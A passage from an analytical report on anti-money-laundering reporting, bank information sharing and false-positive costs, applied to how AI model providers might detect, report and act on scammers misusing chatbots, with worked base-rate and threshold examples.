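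His stronger argument is about privacy. If reports mostly help after police already have a suspect, he says, police could get a warrant for the suspect's bank records, and banks wouldn't need to report millions of other people. This would work for the account the retired teacher paid, because she knows which bank it was at. A warrant to that bank wouldn't reveal the shopkeeper's accounts elsewhere, but a search of FinCEN's database might. Knowing the number of searches isn't enough to judge whether this advantage justifies reporting so many innocent people.

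### How fines can lead to too many reports

Takáts built an economic model of how banks respond to fines. He calls excessive reporting "crying wolf", after the fable in which a boy's false alarms lead people to ignore a real wolf. In one real case, a report wrongly flagged Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader, as a suspected money launderer.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is probably legal but might be money laundering. The bank can pay to check it. The check marks the transaction as suspicious or normal, but is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

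Suppose that 1% of transactions are money laundering and the check is right 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 transactions, the bank flags 1,080 as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. The other 10 laundering transactions are among the 8,920 that it doesn't flag.

The bank will report a normal-looking transaction if

cost of a report < chance it is laundering × chance the government finds out × fine

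The chance that such a transaction is laundering is 10 in 8,920, or about 0.11%. If a report costs the bank $100 and the government discovers one in 1,000 unreported launderers, reporting becomes worthwhile once the fine for not reporting exceeds about $89 million. Above that level, the bank reports every transaction, because it can never be sure that one is innocent.

A small fine doesn't work either, because the bank would save money by not checking at all. If each check costs $1, the bank checks every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones when the fine is between about $1.3 million and $89 million.

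In Takáts's model, the government investigates each transaction in proportion to its chance of being money laundering. When the bank reports everything, the government can no longer tell which transactions deserve more attention, so it spreads its effort evenly.

| Out of 10,000 transactions | The bank reports only suspicious ones | The bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
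| Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Transactions about which the government learns the truth | 89 | 89 |
| Launderers it catches | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The government fully investigates the same number of transactions whether a bank reports everything or reports selectively, but it catches about seven times as many launderers when the bank is selective. Reporting everything gives the government no more information than reporting nothing, and it costs more.

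Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging banks for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the bank would stay selective until the fine reached about $178 million. He also concludes, less intuitively, that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate more, so a bank that missed a launderer would be more likely to be caught, and the same fine would put more pressure on it.

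### Evidence for and against the model

US experience before 2006 fitted the model. Fines and reports increased, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Takáts notes that estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But police priorities also changed greatly after the September 11 attacks, so over-reporting may not be why prosecutions fell.

Italian evidence suggests that pressure can also improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which banks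 under too little pressure report too little, but it means that a rise in reports doesn't prove banks are crying wolf.

The model also assumes that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was. Actual SARs include a written explanation, and police can search them by name, so extra reports do little to hinder a detective who already has a suspect. They are a bigger problem for teams that read new SARs to find cases worth opening, because each weak report takes time away from the others. Over-reporting could therefore make SARs less useful for starting cases even while the number of police searches kept growing.

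The reports are also useful for research. In September 2026, FinCEN used 33,904 reports filed since September 2023 to link about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas scam centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Each report might have been too weak to start an investigation on its own, but together they helped FinCEN estimate the size of the problem and warn banks about it.

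### Changes to US rules in 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programs more by their effectiveness and less by whether staff had followed every procedure. Under the proposal (FinCEN, 2026), banks could move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had set up a sound program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Regulators would generally act on "significant or systemic" failures (Sidley, *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, 2026).

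Banks would have less reason to protect themselves by filing weak reports if they no longer risked punishment for a single missed report. Takáts recommended something close to this. But regulators would also need a way to recognize an effective program, and research on seizures and costs has not produced an agreed measure.

The changes to the rules on company owners, by contrast, reduce the information available to investigators. US companies no longer have to report their real owners to FinCEN. Foreign companies registered to do business in the US still do, but only for owners who are not US persons. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from US companies before the government suspended the requirement in 2025, and it now plans to delete the information about US persons.

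In November, FinCEN proposed another change, to the information that banks collect when a company opens an account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that banks would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account, but could still ask for more information if it would help reduce a risk. The proposal would also specify what banks must learn about each owner, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links this part to immigration status.

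Only the rule that ended ownership reports was final in early December 2026.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Judging banks' programs by effectiveness | Proposed by FinCEN and three bank regulators in April, and by the Federal Reserve in July |
| Ending ownership reports by US companies | Final, in force since August 14 |
| New rules on what banks ask about company owners | Proposed on November 17, still open for comment |

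Regulators also clarified in September what banks can tell customers. SARs remain secret, but, as Morrison Foerster explains, a bank may tell a customer that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud, and ask where the money came from. An innocent shopkeeper could then learn what worried the bank and show it his invoices.

The government still imposes large fines while proposing lighter supervision. FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million in August for willful violations. In October, Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine for failing to control illicit finance (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*). A bank that remembers these fines may keep filing weak reports even if regulators promise to overlook isolated mistakes.

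### The international evaluation of the United States

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published its evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026. Its assessors visited in March (FATF, 2026), so they rated the system as it stood before the final rule on company owners.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) found the US highly or substantially effective in nine of eleven areas, including police work, the supervision of banks and the recovery of criminal assets. It gave its lowest rating to transparency about company owners, which also received the lowest rating in 2016, and to the supervision of professions such as lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Pycraft reports that the US must complete reforms within three years but is not on FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring.

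The assessors had already criticized the US for exempting domestic companies from ownership reports. They estimated that about 11,700 foreign companies a year would still have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. The exemption covers US shell companies like those Findley and colleagues tried to buy in their experiments.

Press coverage of the evaluation varied widely. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) described a mature and highly capable system with some gaps, while Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, wrote that the US was falling short. The ratings partly support both descriptions. The ratings are experts' judgments of how well institutions do their work, so a high rating for recovering criminal assets can coexist with an interception rate below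 1%.

### What a reporting duty might do at model providers

Reporting suspected fraud is currently voluntary for model providers. A law could require it and fine providers for the cases they miss, as the US does with banks. Takáts's economic model suggests that the result would depend heavily on the size of the fines.

The hypothetical provider with 100,000 accounts flagged 80 of its 100 fraudsters and 999 legitimate users. A more sensitive setting might flag 95 of the fraudsters but also 9,990 legitimate users, or 10% of them. If the provider reported every flagged account, police would receive 10,085 reports instead of 1,079, and the share that concerned fraudsters would fall from 7.4% to 0.9%. The provider would file about 600 extra reports for each additional fraudster it flagged, which would cost about $30,000 at $50 a report. It would therefore choose the more sensitive setting if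 it expected to pay more than that for each fraudster it missed.

Providers might have to guard against missed cases even more than banks do. After a scam is discovered, investigators can search the chat records and find a message that looks incriminating in hindsight, even if thousands of honest users sent similar ones. A provider that feared such searches could report every user who translated affectionate messages to strangers.

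On the other hand, a provider can often explain its suspicions better than the bank Takáts describes. It could attach a forged bar card, or a daily list of victims and their "kill" values, and police could see at once that the report deserved attention. This would reduce the dilution he describes, but police would receive material that is much more private than a list of bank transfers.

The effect of a reporting duty would also depend on what the law punished. If it punished only providers that knew about fraud and failed to report it, a provider could lower its risk by looking less closely. If it punished every missed case, providers would over-report. The law could instead require a working detection system and penalize serious failures to run it, as FinCEN proposes for banks. Regulators could test such a system on accounts that police had already linked to scams, and on a sample of legitimate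 accounts to see how many it wrongly reported.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who receives the reports. FinCEN has a database, trained users and teams that look for promising cases, but reports still prompt only a small share of IRS-type police investigations. If providers sent thousands of chat logs to local police forces that had nothing similar, most of the logs would probably go unread. A narrower duty, perhaps covering only accounts with specific evidence of fraud, such as forged credentials used on an identifiable victim, would be easier to handle. Police might still be able to warn that victim before the next payment.

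## Would sharing information between companies help?

Sharing would probably help, because each company that a scam touches sees only part of it. In a large experiment with simulated payments, sharing helped banks find about 12% more criminal accounts. Model providers might gain more, since they rarely learn whether the accounts they suspect were fraudulent. But sharing also passes one company's mistakes on to the others.

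### One scam across several companies

Suppose the scam that cost the retired teacher $6,000 began with an online ad for a dating page. She clicked on it and was soon chatting with a man on a messaging app. A worker in a scam compound used a chatbot to translate the man's side of the conversation. When the man asked for help with a plane ticket, she sent the money from her bank to the shopkeeper's account at another bank.

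| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | The ad, who paid for it, who clicked | The private chat, the payment |
| Messaging app | Phone numbers, how many strangers an account contacts, complaints from users | How the scammer wrote the messages, the payment |
| Model provider | Drafts, translations, replies pasted in by the scammer | Whether anyone received the message or paid |
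| The teacher's bank | The payment and, later, her complaint | The chat, unless she shows it |
| The shopkeeper's bank | Deposits from strangers and quick transfers out | Why the strangers paid |

Other companies have further evidence of scams. In PPC Land's examples, a phone company notices unusual patterns of text messages, and a search engine finds a cluster of new web addresses imitating well-known brands. Almost none of these companies tell each other what they find, even when the same scammer is targeting all their users.

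A provider may not see all of a group's AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operation that used more than one AI model, and a scam group could do the same. Providers also rarely see what reaches the victim. In the Cambodian investment scam that OpenAI reported in October 2025, an investigator could watch the fake WhatsApp group because the scammers happened to text them.

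### Judgments that nobody confirms

The teacher will probably complain to her bank or the police once she realizes what happened. She won't complain to the model provider, because she doesn't know that a chatbot translated the messages. In its evaluation of Singapore, FATF (2026) found that more than 80% of the country's 11,189 money-laundering investigations began with complaints from victims of online fraud like her.

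A provider that receives no complaints mostly has to check its judgments against its own earlier ones. Suppose 100 of its accounts are fraudulent, and its reviewers recognize 40 and record the other 60 as legitimate. A classifier trained on these records might flag the same 40 accounts. Its recall would appear to be 100% when it was really 40%, and collecting more records in the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake.

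A ban doesn't confirm that a user was a scammer either, because an honest user may also leave without appealing if an appeal doesn't seem worth the trouble. Even in the Poipet case, where users discussed individual victims losing thousands of dollars, OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### What changed when UK banks had to repay victims

UK banks receive complaints they can learn from and have a financial reason to act on them. Since October 2024, they and other payment firms have had to repay most people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Some banks had already repaid many victims under a voluntary code, but the requirement for the receiving bank to pay was new.

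The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned a study of the results, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). In an APP (authorised push payment) scam, the victim makes the transfer personally. In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, and rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of small scams.

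Payment firms also changed how they look for fraud. Most of the 23 firms that described their measures had improved their monitoring of outgoing payments. For incoming payments, they mainly added systems to find money mules. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review of its controls because of the new costs. It then built machine-learning models, started holding risky payments for review, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

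It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the rule. It applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and some scammers may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. But fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most, which is consistent with liability making a difference. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction in scams. Victims also recovered more of their money. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, firms now repay 97% of the claims covered by the rule, though only 65% of all losses.

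The results are least reliable for the scams that model providers see most often. For a consistent comparison, Frontier Economics counted only losses from scams that victims reported within six months. Victims of romance and investment scams often take longer to report them. One firm that represents fraud victims found an average delay of as much as 18 months for investment scams. Even if banks passed every complaint to model providers, many would arrive long after the scammer had abandoned the account.

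Liability did less to improve cooperation between firms. Some reported working together more closely on individual cases, but they still had trouble sharing data in real time. A sharing system is of little use until many firms have joined, and small firms may pay more to join than they expect to gain. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled, and no one is clearly responsible for organizing it.

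Like the receiving bank before 2024, a model provider pays nothing when its customer's scam succeeds. Making the provider pay a fair share would be harder, though. A bank transfer has one sender and one receiver, so regulators could split the cost between their banks, but nobody knows how much of a $6,000 loss is due to a translation.

### Project Hertha

Project Hertha tested how much banks gain from the help of a payment system, the network that carries transfers between banks. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England and published the results in 2025. A bank has a lot of information about its own customers but can't follow their money once it reaches another bank. The payment system can, though it has much less information about the people involved.

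BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes the experiment in full. The researchers used AI models trained on anonymized bank data to simulate 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over one year. They then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. For example, some schemes sent money from one account to many, and some moved it in a circle. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were illicit.

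The banks' models could use everything the banks knew about their customers. The payment system's model could use only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The researchers trained the models on seven types of scheme in data from the first nine months and tested them on data from the last three. They left the other three types out of the training data to test whether the models could recognize new types of scheme. Every system flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

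| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the payment system's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and 26% more in the new types of scheme. The rounded figures in the table give slightly smaller gains. Because the systems flagged about as many accounts as there were illicit ones, precision was about the same as recall. So about 56% of the accounts the banks flagged when working alone were innocent, compared with 51% when they had help.

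The banks got these results by using the payment system's risk score as additional evidence. Their models were trained on past investigations to identify when the score was reliable. This worked better than taking the higher of the bank's own score and the payment system's. Banks that replaced their own judgment with the payment system's score did worse than banks working alone. The payment system's score helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of them.

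Confirmed cases made a much larger difference than sharing did. When the payment system's model learned from accounts already known to be illicit, it found 39% of the illicit accounts. Without those examples, it could only look for unusual behavior, and it found 6%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would find about 1%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts the model flagged for unusual behavior were innocent. Confirmed cases helped even with the new types of scheme, where the model found 31% with them and 5% without.

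Model providers have some confirmed cases of fraud, such as accounts used to forge a bar card, but few of scams that leave less obvious evidence in the chat. For these scams, a bank's report that a particular person was defrauded might be more useful to a provider than a large amount of extra data about how its users behave.

The simulation limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. The researchers designed the criminal schemes with advice from experts, so they knew which accounts were involved, whereas a real bank knows only about the crimes that someone has discovered. The simulated criminals didn't change their methods when a system caught them. The researchers designed both the known and the new types of scheme, which may have made the new ones easier to recognize. The simulation included no business accounts, so a man posing as a phone-accessory shop would not have appeared,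 and it covered only one country's payment system.

Real banks are unlikely to reach the 44% in the table, because up to 95% of the alerts from many of their systems are false. The difference between working alone and sharing is probably more informative, but that difference depends on how often real criminals spread their money across several banks. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) calls this kind of analysis "just one piece of the puzzle".

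### How banks share suspicions

In the US, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets banks and other financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. Joining is voluntary. Members that follow the rules are protected from lawsuits over what they share, and they don't have to tell the person concerned.

For years, banks hesitated to use the program for fraud because they weren't sure it was covered. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that a suspicion of fraud is enough, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). Banks can share names, alerts and surveillance footage, even while a payment is under way, but they still can't reveal that a SAR exists. The shopkeeper's bank could therefore warn other banks about him before he applied to them for an account.

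Banks have not used the program heavily. FinCEN (2025) counted more than 6,100 registered institutions in fiscal 2024, but only 1,693 of them mentioned the program in a SAR. They mentioned it in 48,223 SARs, about 1% of the number filed in a typical recent year. These figures predate the change on fraud, and they don't show how many of the shared suspicions were correct. The program is also open only to financial institutions, so a model provider can't use it to ask a bank about a customer.

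Singapore has a more centralized system called COSMIC, which MAS, the country's central bank and financial regulator, built with six large commercial banks (MAS, 2024). The banks can use it to alert each other to customers who show certain warning signs, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. So far, it covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. COSMIC wasn't designed for consumer scams, though a shell company that collects money from scam victims might count as misuse of a company.

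*S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reports that sharing through COSMIC in its first year led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped uncover two suspicious networks. This shows banks acted on the information, but some of the closed accounts may have belonged to honest customers. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS will add more banks and more types of risk to COSMIC within two years.

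### What AI and technology companies share

AI companies mostly share information about scams case by case, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did over the Poipet network. In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that it and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had each shared information that led to further investigations and action against scammers.

A tip from another company can be strong evidence of fraud. Suppose one in 10,000 of a provider's accounts is fraudulent, and a messaging app sends the provider a list of phone numbers it banned for scams. The list matches 20% of the fraudulent accounts. It also matches one in 50,000 honest accounts, because the app banned some numbers by mistake and phone companies reassigned others to new owners. A fraudulent account is therefore 10,000 times as likely to match as an honest one, so a match raises the probability of fraud from 0.01% to about 50%. If the account's own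 activity provides independent evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from a fraudulent account as from an honest one, the probability rises to about 95%.

Information passed from AI providers to banks can be just as useful. A scammer who asks a chatbot to translate payment instructions may paste in the shopkeeper's account number. If the provider could quickly pass that number to the shopkeeper's bank, and privacy law allowed it, the bank might stop the teacher's payment.

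Some standing arrangements now exist:

- Tech Against Scams, a coalition that Fortune (2024) covered at its launch, brought together Meta, the dating company Match and cryptocurrency firms such as Coinbase and Kraken to share information about romance and investment scams.
- The Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit, opened in January 2025 as a clearing house for signs of scams. Google helped to found it.
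- OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025) in December 2025.
- Eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) at a UN summit in Vienna in March 2026.

The accord is the broadest of these commitments by companies that offer AI models. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the signatories besides Google as Adobe, Amazon, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. All the signatories promised to share information about scam trends and detection where the law allows, through bodies such as the Global Signal Exchange. But the accord is voluntary and sets no targets or deadlines, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a signatory is keeping its promises.

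Neither Anthropic nor any bank is on the list, although banks hold most of the confirmed cases. The accord also says payment services should put more obstacles in front of users than messaging and social services do. That is reasonable, since the payment is the last chance to stop a loss, but it also suits signatories that mostly run messaging and social services.

A separate partnership does include banks. The UK government (2026) published the partnership's principles, which are backed by ten countries, the European Union, Meta, Google, Amazon, Match Group, the phone company Virgin Media O2 and the International Banking Federation. Google and Meta develop AI models, so the partnership could lead to a way for banks to share information with some model providers. But the principles cover fraud in general, so a bank would need a more specific agreement to tell a provider about a particular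 account.

### When a shared list is wrong

The main objection to sharing is that a blacklist can spread one company's error to all the others. Suppose the hypothetical provider with 100,000 accounts flags an honest translator. It adds her to a shared list even though only 7.4% of the accounts it flags are fraudulent. Two other providers close her accounts because of the listing, and the first provider then treats their decisions as confirmation that its flag was correct.

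The probability of fraud is still 7.4% after all three companies' decisions, because the other two providers added no evidence to the original flag, which had a likelihood ratio of 80. An investigator who treated the three decisions as independent would count the same evidence three times. The combined ratio would then be 80³, or 512,000, and the probability of fraud would appear to be 99.8%.

Someone in the translator's position may never find out what went wrong. Under section 314(b), a bank can use another bank's suspicion to decide whether to open or keep an account, and neither bank has to tell the customer about the exchange. Several banks could turn away an innocent shopkeeper because of the same message, without the shopkeeper knowing about it.

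Singapore tries to prevent this with a rule that a bank should not end a customer relationship solely because of information from COSMIC. The rule applies even to customers on the system's watchlist, according to The Edge Singapore. MAS also says it will weigh the planned expansion against undue "de-risking", which means dropping customers to avoid risk instead of examining them individually. Project Hertha's results also support the rule, since banks that relied entirely on somebody else's score caught fewer criminals.

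Model providers could adopt the same rule and treat a shared warning as a reason to look at an account. Passing on the evidence, such as the forged bar card, would let the recipient judge it. Each warning should identify the company that first raised it, so that nobody mistakes copies of the warning for independent confirmation. If that company later clears the user, it should tell everyone who received the warning. Phone numbers listed in a warning should have an expiry date, because numbers are reassigned to other people.

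The accord's signatories want governments to protect companies that act against scams in good faith from liability, much as section 314(b) protects banks. Lawmakers could make that protection depend on safeguards like these. Otherwise, a company would have little reason to correct a false warning, since the harm would fall on the user and other companies.

Providers can avoid part of the problem by sharing facts about the scam before they share names. The web address of a fake law firm, a cryptocurrency wallet or the text of a fraudulent ad can help another company find the same operation. Errors are still possible and could harm a real firm with a similar name. But a list of people carries a further risk, because scam compounds can open accounts with their workers' documents. A trafficked worker could escape and find that banks and AI companies still list them as a scammer.

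## How many innocent users would be flagged, and at what cost?

If one in 10,000 of a provider's accounts were fraudulent, a system as accurate as the banks' systems in Project Hertha would flag about 130 honest users for every fraudster it caught. Warning those users would do little harm, but banning them would be indefensible. How many mistakes a provider can accept therefore depends mainly on what it does to the people it flags.

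### A worked example

In Project Hertha's simulated payments, banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts when they flagged the riskiest 1% of all accounts. The following illustration applies this result to a model provider, assuming that 1% of the accounts in the test data were illicit, the share BIS Innovation Hub gives for the training data.

Out of 1.8 million accounts, 18,000 would then be illicit, and the banks would flag 18,000. They would be right about 7,920 of these (a precision of 44%) and wrong about the other 10,080. The banks would therefore flag about 0.57% of the 1,782,000 honest accounts.

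That sounds like a low error rate. But suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its system makes mistakes at the same rates. It catches 4,400 fraudsters and flags about 566,000 honest users:

precision = 4,400 ÷ (4,400 + 566,000) ≈ 0.8%

A flag is as informative at the provider as in the simulation, with a likelihood ratio of about 78 in both. Precision is lower at the provider because fraudsters there are a hundred times rarer than criminals were in the simulation, while honest users are about as common.

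The table shows the result for other base rates.

| Share of accounts that are fraudulent | Fraudsters caught | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 440,000 | 560,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44,000 | 565,000 | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,400 | 566,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 440 | 566,000 | 0.08% |

No provider has published its base rate, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. The number of accounts a provider bans is a poor substitute, because it leaves out fraudsters the provider missed and includes accounts banned for other reasons. The error rates are uncertain too, since nobody knows whether chats separate fraudsters from honest users better or worse than payments do.

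A provider could reduce its mistakes by flagging fewer accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub tested this with the payment system's model, which was slightly less accurate than the banks' models. When the model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, about 0.2% of the total, 5% of those flagged were innocent. At a much looser setting, it found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of the accounts it flagged were innocent. The next table applies these results to the provider with 100 million accounts and 10,000 fraudsters.

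| Setting | Fraudsters caught | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,900 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Medium (1% of accounts in the simulation) | 3,900 | 616,000 | 0.6% |
| Loose | 5,100 | 1.4 million | 0.4% |

The strict row is rough because it is based on only about 25 mistaken flags, but the differences between settings are large. Moving from strict to medium adds about 300 honest users for each extra fraudster, and moving from medium to loose adds about 650.

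The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, similarly warns that a bank's system is likely to be ineffective if it aims for 100% recall, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The group argues that banks may find more valuable cases if they accept missing some of the kind they reported in the past.

### When to act on a flag

A provider can decide whether to act on a flag by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the account is fraudulent, A the cost of acting against an honest user, and H the cost of holding back when the user is a fraudster. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of holding back is p × H. Acting is better when

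p > A ÷ (A + H)

H includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. A warning might scare off a few scammers, while a ban stops all of them, at least until they open new accounts. A and H therefore differ between actions, and so does the threshold. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost to an honest user (A) | Harm prevented if the user is a fraudster (H) | Act if the probability of fraud is above |
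|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $0.10 | $20 | 0.5% |
| Rate limit (a cap on how much the account can use the model) | $2 | $100 | 2% |
| Identity check | $10 | $200 | 5% |
| Ban | $500 | $1,000 | 33% |

If one account in 10,000 is fraudulent, a flagged account has a 0.8% chance of being fraudulent, which justifies only a warning. If one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the chance rises to 7.2%, which is enough to justify a rate limit or an identity check. A flag alone would justify a ban only if one in 100 were fraudulent.

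The rule compares each action with doing nothing, but a provider usually has milder options. Compared with an identity check, a ban prevents an extra $800 of harm from a fraudster and costs an honest user an extra $490. The provider should therefore choose a ban over an identity check only if the probability that the user is a fraudster is above 490 ÷ (490 + 800), or about 38%.

Mild actions also give the provider time to look for better evidence. Suppose a reviewer finds a forged credential in one of the flagged accounts, and such forgeries are 2,000 times as common among flagged fraudsters as among flagged honest users. The probability of fraud then rises from 0.8% to about 94%, well above the threshold for a ban. But a warning also prompts a real scammer to be more careful, which is partly why banks keep their reports secret.

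OpenAI already uses graduated responses. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. After repeated misuse, OpenAI could remove access to one service or close the whole account. For the worst violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, it closed accounts without first taking these steps. OpenAI says it considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has committed others before. Both factors fit the rule, since severity increases H and a history of violations increases p.

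The hardest part of weighing wrongful bans against missed scams is deciding whose losses to count. When a provider bans an honest subscriber, it loses a subscription, but the user may lose days of work. When it misses a scammer, a victim loses money. A provider that counted only its own losses might hesitate to ban a suspicious customer who pays $200 a month, yet ban free users on slight suspicion because they bring in no revenue.

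### The cost of investigating alerts

Someone usually has to review an account before a serious step such as a ban. Banks have long experience of how much time this kind of work takes. FinCEN estimates that filing a suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), in which five industry groups object to that estimate, cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that found an average of 21.41 hours. The groups benefit from a high number because they want FinCEN to recognize how much work the reports take.

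Much of the gap exists because the two figures count different work. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that FinCEN's estimate leaves out reviewing alerts and turning some of them into cases. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of 11 banks by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that on average about 83% of the banks' spending on suspicious activity reporting went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7% to completing and filing the reports. Seven percent of 21.41 hours is about 1.5 hours, which is not far from FinCEN's estimate.

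The cost of a SAR at these banks ranged from $309 to $17,773. The highest-cost bank filed only two in 2018, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours. At the lowest-cost bank, most SARs were about customers who split up cash deposits to avoid a report, and each took less than two hours. Two cases are too few to establish what a fraud investigation costs, but they show that one can take much longer than spotting a simple pattern.

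Another of these banks reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine SARs. At $4,088 per SAR, it spent about $37,000, or $5 per alert. If the provider in the worked example paid the same for each of its 570,000 flags, the reviews would cost about $3 million, or roughly $680 for each of the 4,400 fraudsters.

A large AI company could easily afford that. But the bank's cost per alert was low because it dismissed more than 99% of alerts without an investigation, and a chat history may take longer to judge than a list of payments. If each review took an hour and cost $40, the total would be about $23 million, or more than $5,000 per fraudster.

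Spending little on each review also risks missing fraud. In the worked example, a reviewer who cleared every account without reading anything would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every fraudster. A provider could test for this by adding accounts confirmed as fraudulent to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

The bank figures also help explain why a provider might ask only flagged users for ID. GAO estimated that the 11 banks spent an average of $15 per new account on finding out who the customer was and what the account was for. At that price, checking 570,000 flagged users would cost about $8.6 million, while checking all 100 million would cost $1.5 billion. An automated ID check should cost less because it collects less information than a bank does, but checking everyone would still cost about 175 times as much as checking only flagged users.

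### Account closures and debanking

A bank can also save money by refusing customers who are likely to require a lot of compliance work. GAO found that the banks in its study limited certain higher-risk products and services to control their compliance costs. One credit union with less than $200 million in assets filed 17,691 reports of large cash transactions in 2018, many of them for customers such as check cashers and money transmitters. Two community banks of about the same size filed 29 and 23. The credit union kept these customers, but another institution might have refused them to avoid the expense.

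Under the threshold rule, a bank could drop large numbers of customers who are probably honest. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns a bank $500 a year, and the bank expects to lose $100,000 in fines and legal costs if the business is laundering money (both amounts are invented). Counting only its own costs, the bank should close the account once the probability of laundering exceeds 500 ÷ 100,500, or about 0.5%. At that threshold, up to 199 of every 200 businesses it drops could be honest. The calculation leaves out the owner's lost sales because the bank doesn't pay for them.

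Banks can apply this reasoning to a whole trade or country without examining individual customers, much as the banks in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's experiment turned away customers linked to Pakistan more often.

Customers sometimes suspect other motives, such as politics. The British dispute over "debanking" became national news in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account and an internal document turned out to discuss his political views. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in August 2025 against closing accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. Such disputes are hard to settle because a bank that closed an account partly because of a SAR can't say so, and the customer can't tell whether the reason was political.

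In 2025, Thai banks froze accounts on a large scale as they and the authorities tried to stop money mules from moving the proceeds of online scams. A food seller can receive stolen money just by selling lunch to somebody who has it, so tracing the money can lead to honest shops. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the freezes had hit merchants, small business owners and ordinary workers, and that people queued at cash machines across the country. Thai PBS World reported that many small retailers complained of little or no warning and no way to challenge the decision.

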